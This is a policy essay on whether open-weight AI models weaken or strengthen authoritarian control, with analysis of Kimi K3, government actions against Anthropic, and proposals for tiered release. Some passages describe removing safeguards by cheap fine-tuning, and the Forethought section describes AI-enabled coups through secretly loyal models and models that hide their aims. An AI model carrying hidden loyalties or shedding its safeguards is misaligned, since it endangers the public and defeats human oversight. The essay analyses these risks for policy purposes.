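# Open-source AI and authoritarian control, and the pace of state and private AI projects

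## Open models, state projects and the ways a government can shape AI

When a developer publishes an AI model, anyone can download it and run it on their own machines, and neither the developer nor a government can then recall it. If the developer instead keeps the model on its own servers, people use it over the internet on terms that the developer sets and a government can change. People disagree about whether publishing models makes it harder for authoritarian governments (those that rule without free elections or independent courts) to shape AI. The answer depends partly on how quickly a government can develop AI itself, because a government that cannot get what it wants from published models or private companies may try to build its own model.

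### Weights, compute and the meaning of "open"

Services such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are mostly very long lists of numbers called weights or parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly shows the model text, compares its predictions with what comes next, and adjusts the numbers slightly. Anyone with the trained numbers and some fairly standard software can then run the model. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. The download is 1.56 terabytes, as the software blogger Willison (2026) noted, so it fits on an ordinary hard drive.

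Running K3 takes many specialised chips, because a model answers quickly only when its weights sit in the chips' memory. K3's weights alone would fill a dozen Nvidia H200s, a common data-centre chip with 141 gigabytes of memory. The processing power used to train and run models is called compute, and it is measured in chips or in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Even a developer can run short of compute. Three days after unveiling K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because demand had overwhelmed its capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

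Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further to change how it behaves. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, give the example of training a general model on Stephen Sondheim's musicals until it writes lyrics in his style. The same method can remove safeguards, the training and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful acts. Someone did this to Llama, Meta's family of published models, and the result circulated as badLlama. Nobel and colleagues estimate that removing such safeguards costs less than $200. Fine-tuning takes far less compute than the original training, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, so people who could never train a large model themselves can still fine-tune one.

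Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. It does not require the stronger model's weights, so a company that keeps its weights private but sells access to the model can still have its model distilled. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* raised the suspicion that Moonshot had used distillation, because K3 scored close to the best American models on popular benchmarks but well behind them in cyber-security and mathematics. This is weak evidence, because a company that had trained hard for the popular benchmarks would get the same pattern of scores without distillation.

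A closed model is available only as a service because its developer keeps the weights private. Anthropic's Claude Fable models are a current example. An open-weight model, such as Kimi K3, has weights that anyone can download, run and modify, though the training data and code may stay private. An open-source model comes with its weights, training code and enough information about its data for others to study and rebuild it. Apertus, a Swiss model, meets that standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes how a public consortium trained it on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

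Companies and newspapers often say "open source" when they mean open weights. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, compared sixteen notable open releases with the definition kept by the Open Source Initiative, which sets the usual standard for open-source software. None included the account of its training data that the definition requires. Moonshot uses the term "open weight". Its licence requires a business that sells access to models, and whose group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months, to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

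### What a downloader can and cannot do

Anyone who downloads K3 can run it on hardware that Moonshot cannot see and fine-tune it for any purpose. They can also inspect it, although people can learn very little from reading the raw weights, according to WAM's *China’s Moonshot releases breakthrough AI model for free download* (2026). In practice, inspecting a model means asking it thousands of questions or measuring what happens inside it while it answers. A downloader can do both without the developer watching or limiting the tests.

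Someone who downloads a model without its training data cannot retrain it from scratch or change its architecture (its basic design), and has to wait for the original developer to produce a better version. Nobel and colleagues compare the model to a cake, because nobody can work back with confidence from a cake to its ingredients and baking. They conclude that no engineer outside Meta could have used Llama 2 to build the next best thing.

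That is right about the weights alone, but developers can also learn other things from a published model. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, an analysis by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, cites a submission reporting that leading Chinese laboratories used Llama's architecture and training process to train their own models, which performed about as well. They still had to find the data and the compute, which are the real barrier and keep out hobbyists much more effectively than governments.

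Some safeguards are not included when a developer publishes a model's weights. Mistral, a French company, published the weights of its trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4 in the autumn of 2026. It warned that the download does not include the protections running on its own servers, and that teams hosting the model must supply their own, according to a Russian-language news report, *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026). A developer also cannot fix a mistake by withdrawing the model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress in *Beyond the Binary* that people can copy and share published weights indefinitely, and that developers have little power to enforce their licence terms.

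### How far a government can be involved

Every large AI project involves government to some degree. The lightest form of involvement is regulation, where the state sets rules and the developer does the rest. For example, China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to both open and closed models and deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, according to Özcan and colleagues. A government can go further by funding a developer, or by buying from one and using the contract to set terms. The strongest form is a state-led project, in which the government decides when training starts and stops and acquires the finished model. None of the best-known developers currently works this way.

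Apertus was publicly funded but not state-led. Public institutions paid for it and provided their supercomputers, while researchers ran the project and made its decisions.

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, has raised a great deal of private money and some state money. When it first took outside investment, in June 2026, it raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), including about 20 billion from its founder, Liang Wenfeng. The other investors had to go through a partnership that Liang manages and got no votes, except for China's state-backed AI fund, which invested directly and kept its voting rights, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. By October the company had raised about 100 billion yuan in its latest round. The internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL were among the largest investors, according to The Business Times'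 *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* adds that some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions took part. A voting stake gives the state some influence over the company but does not by itself let officials start or stop a training run.

Moonshot is slightly closer to a purely private company. Its backers are mostly technology companies and venture capital firms, though The Business Times' *China’s Moonshot AI in talks on pre-IPO funds at US$50 billion value* also lists the state-backed China Mobile and a Beijing government-backed AI fund. Chinese officials can probably ask more of either company than its shareholdings suggest. Regulators have reportedly opened a data-security investigation into both, according to The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*.

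The American AI companies are privately owned, but the government has intervened more abruptly against Anthropic than against any of the others. The dispute began over procurement. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*. Mondaq's *License To Model* reports that the government proposed contract terms giving it free rein over the AI tools it buys. In March 2026 the government declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two separate laws, which allows it to bar its contractors from using the company's products. A California court threw out one designation in August as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, but a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September by two votes to one. The appeals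 court gave weight to Anthropic's theoretical ability to influence the model through updates, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an account of the two cases by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

A second intervention used export law. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains that Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for all customers. The government feared that users could get round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique it had seen turned up only minor, known flaws that other public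 models could also find. Access returned around 1 July, and Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its future frontier models (the most capable at a given date) for testing before release, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

OpenAI is in a similar but less dramatic position. *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026) reported in late June that the White House was also pressing for limits on OpenAI's latest models. A state-led project would go well beyond such restrictions. Still, the American cases suggest that the share of public money in a project is a poor guide to how much control the government has over it. Anthropic's best product was off the market within hours of a single letter, even though investors had valued the company at $965 billion.

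### Four routes to influence

An authoritarian government could shape AI by four routes, and openness does not bear on them all in the same way.

1. Military and police use: the government builds or obtains the strongest systems for its own forces.
2. Censorship: it controls what the models that other people use will say.
3. Dependence: it makes others rely on its models.
4. Takeover: a leader or party comes to power inside a democracy, or entrenches itself there, by controlling AI.

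Openness does nothing to prevent military and police use, and may well assist it. Meta's licence for Llama forbade military applications, but Llama allegedly ended up in Chinese military work anyway, as Özcan and colleagues recount. NTIA explains that a developer would struggle to stop this because the weights run on local machines, where the developer can't monitor their use. A government that downloads a finished model also needs much less of the computing hardware that American export controls try to deny it. NTIA conceded that the size of the effect was unknown, since a country's own military research might have produced the same results. Closed models have not kept such users out entirely either. OpenAI told the agency that hackers linked to foreign states had used ChatGPT, but that it could detect them and disrupt their work because the model ran on servers under its control.

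Openness helps most against censorship. If a government orders a company to block answers about a massacre or a banned party, the company can filter them on its own servers or train the model to refuse. Someone abroad who downloads the weights doesn't get the server filter, for the same reason that they don't get Mistral's safeguards. If the refusal is trained into the weights, they must try to remove it by fine-tuning, and how well that works has to be tested. In both cases, people who keep using the company's own app gain nothing.

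Openness reduces users' dependence on a developer mainly because the developer can no longer cut off their access to the model. Willison noted that seven providers were already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, on the day Moonshot published the weights. If Beijing ordered Moonshot to shut down its service, providers running the model on their own machines could continue. Fable 5's customers had no such fallback in June. But these providers have only the current K3, and they depend on Moonshot and on what its government permits for a successor. NTIA, writing about American models, counted their wide use abroad as a way for the United States to set global norms for AI. Wide use of Chinese models would presumably give China the same influence.

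Takeover is the hardest of the four to judge. A government that wants to surveil its citizens on a large scale might find that the company with the best model refuses to help. Anthropic's stand on domestic surveillance is an example. Such a refusal would matter much less if capable open weights were available, because officials could run the model themselves and fine-tune it to comply. But if a country gets all its AI from two or three closed companies, its government has only those companies to pressure. The June order took a model away from journalists and opposition parties along with other users. If they had been running open weights on their own machines, they would still have had a model to use.

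### From R1 to Kimi K3

These questions became pressing in January 2025, when DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Özcan and colleagues note that R1 was comparable to a closed model OpenAI announced at about the same time. DeepSeek's apparent ability to compete at a fraction of the usual cost set off a fall in world markets, which The Business Times put at about $1 trillion. Until then, the best-known open-weight models had come from Meta, an American company.

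OpenAI followed in August 2025 with gpt-oss, two models under a permissive licence. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. In its launch post on the Kimi website, the company conceded that K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but claimed that it beat every other model the company had tested. Shares in AI companies fell. The Business Times reported that on 21 July the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States would examine open models from abroad and act on any evidence that their makers had stolen American companies' intellectual property. According to Mozilla, Washington later debated a ban that summer and decided against it.

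## The case that open models limit authoritarian control

In July 2026, much of the American technology industry opposed restrictions that the US government was considering on Chinese models. On 22 July, more than 200 start-ups, writing as the Little Tech Association, warned the Commerce Secretary and the president's science adviser that a ban could weaken young American companies and create a monopoly among the largest ones, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. Two days later, 25 companies and other organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which became the best-known statement of the case for open models.

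### The letter of 24 July 2026

The signatories argue that a country relying on a few closed models has a few single points of failure. Someone can breach or misuse such a model, or it can go wrong in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and its customers have no alternative. They also argue that people defending computer systems need models as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, faced this problem that month. After an autonomous AI attack on the company, its security team could not use a leading American model because of the model's guardrails, so the team used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the letter that broad access might equally favour attackers.

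The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They ask the government to avoid early restrictions, widen access to compute for start-ups and researchers, and pay for shared datasets and testing tools. They defend distillation as a normal technique but accept that the law should deal with unlawful copying of closed models.

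The original 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed, and The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that they had the most to gain from a crackdown. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 signatories on 2 August, and Microsoft counted more than 270 a day later, including Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic had still not signed. Signing required little of Google and OpenAI, because the letter does not commit anyone to publish a model.

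Many signatories stand to make money from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, suggests that users of open models could become its main customers as OpenAI and Anthropic design their own chips. Replit, which builds its products on other companies' models, told her it would welcome the pressure on prices. Together AI and Fireworks AI sell access to open models on their own servers. OpenAI's interest is less direct. It had to work closely with officials before it released GPT-5.6 Sol, and Forlini thinks it may therefore fear a government that decides which models companies can offer.

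The companies' stake in the outcome doesn't make them wrong, but the letter is poor evidence that they are worried about authoritarian rule. It is mostly about American competition and security, and it mentions neither China nor authoritarian governments. Civil-liberties groups and researchers have made the political case more fully.

### Nuclear power or solar power

A year before the letter, Jay Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), asked whether language models will be more like nuclear power or solar power. The political theorist Langdon Winner had contrasted nuclear power, which needs guards and central management, with solar power, which people can install on a small scale. *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI* (Stanley, 2025) starts from a similar remark by George Orwell, that tanks suit despots because they are expensive and hard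 to make, while rifles are democratic.

Stanley most fears a world in which everybody uses models from one company or a handful. Those companies could filter what people learn, record what they ask and refuse service to anyone they chose, much as card companies already block payments to journalists whom officials dislike. A government would not need to own the companies, since big companies have often accommodated authoritarian rulers. Stanley suggests watching how much it costs to train a good model, whether people can run useful models on their own hardware, and how well open research is doing. He doesn't think the technology alone settles the matter. Soviet dissidents spread banned texts with photocopiers, but a manufacturer can build a copier that marks every page with an identifier for the machine.

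The internet is an obvious precedent, and supporters of openness draw different lessons from it. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, credits the engineers who kept its protocols open with stopping telecoms and computing companies from owning it. Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024), in *Openness in Artificial Intelligence Models*, a paper for the think tank New America, observe that a few large companies came to dominate it anyway. An article on the law and policy site Just Security adds that China paired the internet with ever stricter controls, and that the internet ended up entrenching authoritarian rule there. Open protocols evidently were not enough, because it also mattered who controlled the services people built on them.

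### Exit

A company that runs a model for its users can cut them off or monitor them, by its own choice or on a government's orders. It can also raise the price. Users who run the weights on their own machines avoid all three. Scott Alexander writes in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten) that open weights are the only way for users to truly own an AI. He fears that without them people may end up as "corporate serfs".

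Customers of Claude Fable 5 ran into all three problems within about a month. Anthropic said in its June statement that it kept their data for 30 days to study attempts to get round the model's safeguards. The export order then shut out everyone who was not American, including Britons, as Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, complained in Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. DeepLearning.AI's *Fable’s Return and Fallout* describes this as the first time a government's intervention had suspended general access to a model. When Fable returned on 1 July, Anthropic redirected some cybersecurity questions to a weaker model. Subscribers complained that they would soon have to pay extra once they had spent half their allowance on Fable.

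Anthropic had reasons for each of these steps, but its customers had no say in them. A developer can also make changes to a hosted model that are hard to notice, but it cannot alter a copy stored on someone else's computer. Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, objects to a policy, since reversed, under which Anthropic silently gave worse answers to people who seemed to be using its model to train a competitor.

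It is less clear how much being able to leave an AI provider helps people who live under an authoritarian government. They need chips to run an open model, and their government can seize machines, forbid hosting companies to run the model, or make those companies keep logs. Someone who rents a server in the country has only switched from one company the government can compel to another. The people who gain most live abroad or can run a model privately on their own computer.

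Even they may find it hard to leave. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, argues that power is moving from the model to the software around it, which determines what the model can read, remember and do. Krikorian is the technology chief of Mozilla, which signed the letter. He compares users of closed software to farmers who owned their tractors but had to get the software keys from the manufacturer. A person whose email, history and settings are held in a closed company's program is stuck with that company, whether or not the underlying model is open. Trivedi and Meysenburg had already included open standards for switching between models in their definition of openness, alongside code, licences and information about data and risks.

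### Inspection

Outsiders can find out what a developer or government has built into a model only if they are free to test it. Stanley's *Open vs. Closed* (2025) mentions racial and political bias, censorship and security traps as things they might find. If they find a fault, they can publicise it, try to remove it or train a competing model without it. The search company Perplexity tried to remove censorship from DeepSeek's R1 by fine-tuning it to discuss subjects that the Chinese government suppresses.

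Researchers can test closed models too, but the developer can close their accounts or change the model before others repeat an experiment. Researchers who have the weights avoid both problems. They can also retrain the model to see what it then outputs, which is rarely possible with a closed model.

A model's weights alone do not show why it behaves as it does. Trivedi and Meysenburg, who are concerned with democratic accountability, point out that nobody can properly audit a decision without knowing how the model reached it. They want developers to disclose where their data came from, what misuse they expect, and who made the main technical decisions. K3 falls well short of that. Trivedi and Meysenburg still advise governments against export controls, licensing requirements or broad liability for open models, because such rules would keep most of AI in the hands of companies that already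 dominate search, social media and cloud computing.

### Which countries publish

The competition argument is about who publishes the models that everybody else builds on. Just Security argues that AI will probably come to rest on open-source projects, as much of the world's software already does on projects such as Linux and Python. Whoever maintains the leading open models will influence what others build with them, and that will be China if Western governments hold back their own developers. The ATOM Project, an American campaign for open models, makes a similar argument about research. Google published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and the whole field built on it. The ATOM Project argues that leadership in research is now shifting to China because Chinese companies routinely publish their work in this way and American companies do so less and less.

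This is in tension with the exit argument, because any influence China gains over users of its models reduces the independence they get from holding the weights. Both arguments are partly right. A Brazilian bank that ran K3 on its own machines would control its copy, so it would matter less that a Chinese company trained the model. But the bank would still depend on Moonshot for the next version, and its copy would have whatever habits Moonshot trained into it.

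The two arguments also lead to different policies. The exit argument is a reason not to ban Chinese models, since they free their users as much as American ones do. The competition argument is a reason for democracies to publish more, and someone could accept it and still support a ban. Stanley rejects the idea of a race. He thinks an open, international research effort makes it less likely that any one country will dominate.

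Linux gives some reason not to fear Chinese influence through open models. Governments and companies all over the world, including in China, run it without taking orders from its maintainers. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because nobody can read a model's weights to see what it does, as programmers can with Linux's code.

### Dispersal and AI-enabled coups

Supporters of dispersal want many people to have comparable AI, so that no ruler or company boss can use it to overpower everyone else. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what could happen otherwise. It counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies have seldom had one, because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect the same of each other. The paper considers AI that surpasses the best human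 experts at hacking, weapons design and political strategy, a level far beyond the models of April 2025. It concludes that a small group, or even one person, could use such AI to seize power in an established democracy, and it describes three mechanisms: loyal AI workforces, secret loyalties and exclusive access.

Even dictators need soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse to fire on a crowd or shut down a parliament. Replacing them with AI systems that obey one person without exception would remove that check. Forethought gives the example of a head of state who insists, during international tension, that new military robots follow his orders as commander-in-chief. The robots are trained to obey both him and the law, but nobody specifies which comes first.

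Open weights would not prevent this and might make it easier. Forethought wants AI companies to train their models to refuse such orders. It also wants them to write limits into government contracts, because a government cannot change a contract on its own. Officials with a good enough open model could get around both safeguards, just as they could get around Anthropic's stand on surveillance.

The head of an AI company might instead create secret loyalties, by telling the AI systems that do the company's research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would pass this loyalty on to its successors, until the armed forces were using systems that would one day act on his command. Researchers have already built simple models that hide their aims until they get the chance to act on them.

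Inspection should help against secret loyalties, but the weights alone may not be enough. Forethought wants auditors to have the training data too, and ideally the training code and the history of changes to it, because inserting a loyalty may take unusual techniques that would show up there. An auditor could get much of this for Apertus, the Swiss open-source model, but not for K3.

Forethought also recommends that armed forces use AI from several independent developers, so that one compromised supplier is not enough to carry out a coup. Open models could increase the number of suppliers, but the added suppliers would not all be independent. If five contractors fine-tune the same downloaded model, a loyalty hidden in it could end up in all five systems.

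Of the ways AI could enable authoritarian control, open weights most directly weaken exclusive access to strong models. Forethought expects rising costs, faster research and government centralisation to leave fewer leading developers. Within each developer, AI would replace staff, and access to the strongest models would narrow, perhaps to a few executives or officials. They could use abilities that nobody else could match to plan a campaign or break into military systems. When a developer publishes a strong model, legislators, courts, journalists and other companies get some of the same abilities.

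Open models do not give their users the abilities of models that developers keep to themselves. Companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and Astral Codex Ten estimates that the best open-weight models are about six months behind the closed frontier. That gap is modest at an ordinary pace of progress, but if AI greatly accelerates AI research, it could become large enough to make a coup possible.

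Forethought would make strategic abilities public wherever possible, but give hacking abilities first to people who secure critical systems and keep military abilities under the oversight of several government bodies. It reasons that a coup is most likely when one person or group controls a dangerous ability, but that publishing that ability also gives it to terrorists and hostile states. Sharing it among several trusted institutions lowers both risks. This analysis is therefore a strong argument for dispersing AI, but a much weaker one for publishing the weights of the most dangerous models.

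### Weights without compute

The main objection to dispersal is that a model gives its holder little power without the compute to run it. Suppose a newspaper rents sixteen H200 chips, enough to hold K3 with some memory to spare, while a government has a million. The government can run 62,500 times as many copies of the same model. Forethought calculates that an AI company might run between one and ten billion copies of a human-level system by 2030, if such systems become as efficient as the human brain. Working around the clock, these copies would do the work of five to fifty billion people. Forethought accepts that power could stay concentrated even if everyone had the model, because only a few would have the compute to get the best out of it.

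The same shortage keeps most people from building a better model. When OpenAI planned in 2016 to publish its work, some critics feared that anyone with a copy could become a leading AI developer. Alexander, one of those critics, explains in Astral Codex Ten that they had not foreseen how much compute the field would need.

Supporters of openness mostly accept that open weights are not enough. Konwinski estimates that training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars. He wants public and charitable money to fund a research commons where academics could work on frontier-scale machines, but he admits that even a well-funded one would have less to spend than the largest companies. The signatories of the July letter also ask for wider access to compute.

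Their best answer is that a lot of useful work needs only one copy of a model. A reporter can search leaked ministry files, or a lawyer check an emergency decree, without a data centre. Small models are also getting much better. In *Small personalized language models*, Raffel points to Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba that runs at a useful speed on a recent MacBook Pro. On an index that combines many benchmarks, it scores about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model that Anthropic released in September 2025. Raffel warns that such scores are an imperfect measure of usefulness. Even so, a government would have to search people's laptops to stop them from using a model like this.

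A copy of a model's weights is of little use for work that takes enormous amounts of compute, such as reading a whole population's messages, attacking thousands of computer systems at once or training the next frontier model. A government with large data centres would therefore keep most of its advantage even if every citizen had the same weights. CSET expects open models to reduce the concentration of power in the AI industry, because more people can do research without depending on a few rich companies. That seems likely for small experiments, but for larger ones most researchers would have to rent chips from cloud companies, and a government could order those companies to cut them off.

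## The case for withholding the most capable models

Most people who favour withholding want developers to keep back only the most capable models, at least until someone has tested whether those models could help kill large numbers of people or disable vital systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the best-known defender of this view. He set it out on 27 July 2026, the day Moonshot published the weights of K3.

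### Amodei's two fears

While the US government was considering a ban on Chinese models, some people accused Anthropic of wanting one to protect its business. Amodei replied in a statement on Anthropic's website that the company had never asked for a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, because they cost nothing beyond the compute to run them.

Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States has. That government could use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people far more deeply. The danger is the same whether or not it publishes its model. Amodei thinks the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army, for drones, and to its Ministry of State Security, for surveillance.

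His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will act against their developers' intentions. Publishing a model's weights increases these risks, because developers can hardly apply safeguards to the model, cannot monitor its use and cannot withdraw it. But banning American companies from using open-weight models would not help, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to plan these attacks.

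Amodei proposes three measures instead:

1. The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling. China makes few such chips itself, and models improve predictably with compute, so Amodei concludes that China cannot overtake the United States without American chips.
2. It should act against industrial-scale distillation, which gives Chinese developers better models than their chips would otherwise allow. Amodei thinks distillation can bring them within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it.
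3. Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests before release.

The reasoning behind the first two measures, which concern China's own models, also applies to what American companies should publish. If distillation is dangerous because it narrows the gap to a few months, publishing the weights of the best American model would be more dangerous, because it would close the gap on the day of release. Chip controls would then limit only how many copies China could run and how fast it could build a successor.

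The third measure could keep some models closed without any ban. Suppose a model refuses to help with biological weapons but would give expert help once someone had removed its safeguards. Testers might reasonably pass it if the developer hosts it, but if the developer plans to publish the weights, the testers should remove the safeguards first, and the model would fail. Amodei wants tests to settle how much riskier open models are, and he mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio that might make them safer. He is right that the measure does not ban open weights as a category, but it could have the same effect as a ban for the most capable models.

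Amodei accepts that the tests would have to be global, so the Chinese government would have to agree to them. He hopes it might agree to tests for biological weapons risks, which threaten China too. Without that agreement, an American law could not stop Moonshot from publishing an untested model.

### A decision nobody can reverse

When nobody is sure what a model can do, its developer has a reason to wait, because it can publish the model later but can't take it back once it is published. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours of a government order and restored it less than three weeks later, so the harm was limited even if the order was a mistake. If someone discovered that K3 could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, neither Moonshot nor Beijing could switch off the copies people had already downloaded. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks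 of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help after publication, but only if governments apply them at the right points.

Özcan and colleagues add that the absence of a catastrophe so far does not show that open models are safe. Governments do not systematically test models in advance, so they may learn that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after someone has misused it.

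*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a blog post from February 2026, points out that publishing a model's weights also defeats the protections that closed developers use. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse dangerous requests, runs a separate program that blocks answers about biological weapons, and can close a user's account, but none of these measures stops someone who runs the weights on their own machine.

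People also routinely strip out the trained refusals. Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models with every safeguard deliberately removed, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel. Hundreds of them derive from OpenAI's gpt-oss. Even well-meaning users can weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model, and standard tests often miss the damage. Researchers are trying to build safeguards that resist tampering, or to erase dangerous knowledge from a model before release. Critics object that these methods weaken useful abilities or that users can get round them.

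Publishing a model also gives it to everyone at once, including the governments that Amodei fears. A closed developer can refuse to serve a secret police force if it recognises the customer. The February post argues that authoritarian governments already use DeepSeek and Kimi models for surveillance, so chip controls are a much weaker defence than Amodei thinks.

The argument from irreversibility is weaker when other developers are close behind. If Moonshot will publish an equally capable model in six months, an American company that withholds its model gives the world six months to prepare. That is useful for computer security, because software companies can find and repair flaws in that time, but much less useful for biology. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years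 even in the best case, such as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid vaccines. A single company can therefore do little about this danger by withholding its own model, even though it is the danger that most justifies withholding.

Some forecasters expect closed models to solve this problem. In an exchange reproduced in the February post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, suggested that governments would probably catch a terrorist group using an open model, because they would by then have far more powerful AI and unprecedented powers of surveillance. The post objects that this would mean monitoring most people who use open models worldwide. That should alarm anyone who supports open models because they fear authoritarian control. It also gives them a reason to accept some withholding, since a government has less excuse to watch everybody's computers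 if the most dangerous models are not on them.

### Tiered release

Developers have options between publishing a model and keeping it entirely private. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose that developers decide how widely to share a model based on its tested risk. Their stages fall into roughly four tiers.

| Tier | Who gets access | What would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Public download | Anyone | Tests against specific threats show that the risk is low |
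| Verified download | Approved researchers, who receive the weights | The model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value |
| Sandbox | A wider group, who use the model without receiving its weights | People can do useful experiments without the weights |
| No release | Nobody outside | No available safeguard makes release safe enough |

They expect most models to stay in the top tier. The second copies how medical databases such as UK Biobank share sensitive records with approved researchers, who must keep them secure.

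Özcan and colleagues leave the thresholds to government AI safety institutes, which would set them with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and, where necessary, security agencies that hold classified information. They suggest basing the decision on the "safety case" used by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which a developer states exactly what it claims about a system's safety and supports this with evidence and argument. The institutes would also have to coordinate internationally, because people anywhere can download a model.

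At present each company decides for itself whether to release a model. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That summer an updated version of DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure a model's ability to help make weapons, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous, but no common standard required DeepSeek to test for this.

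Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, it delayed the release, fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. Özcan and colleagues call this standard a moving target. If every developer asks only whether its model adds much danger to what people can already download, each release could pass while the total danger keeps growing, a problem that fixed thresholds would prevent.

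Verified download is the weakest tier because one careless or dishonest researcher could leak a model's weights and make them public permanently. A single leaked copy works as well as the original, whereas a thief usually needs many stolen medical records to profit. A stolen record harms the patient, but it does not become more harmful as medicine advances. A sandbox is much safer for the most dangerous models, but it gives researchers less freedom because they need the developer's permission and can run only the experiments that the developer's servers allow.

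### Spending a lead on safety

The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined a different drawback of openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He asked how openness affects two problems: getting very advanced AI to do what its designers intend, and getting the people who control it to use it for the common good. He wrote before ChatGPT, when companies had no models comparable to K3, so he focused mostly on published code, algorithms and ideas.

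Bostrom reasons that if everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their compute and data, so more of them stay close to the frontier. Suppose the leading developer has built a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, but needs another six months to install and test the controls. It can wait if its lead is a year, but if its lead is only a month, a less careful competitor would overtake it. A developer with a short lead would also lose it if the controls made the system less effective, for example by making it run a hundred times slower. More competitors also make it more likely that at least one will go ahead without proper controls.

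Bostrom credits openness with several benefits. It makes a small group less likely to monopolise advanced AI, which was a stated reason for founding OpenAI. Outsiders can look for safety problems that a developer has overlooked or would rather ignore. Developers also have less reason to rush if they expect to share in the results whoever finishes first. In *Clopen AI*, an early response to Bostrom's paper, Krakovna (2016) noted that people working on AI safety disagreed about openness, and thought that many were right to fear concentrated power.

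Bostrom tentatively concludes that a tighter race is, on balance, bad for humanity's long-term survival. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might disagree, because openness could bring the benefits of AI sooner and spread them more widely. He also suggests that developers could be open early on, when openness has few drawbacks, and stop later. But if developers can stop whenever they like, any promise they make to share is not credible.

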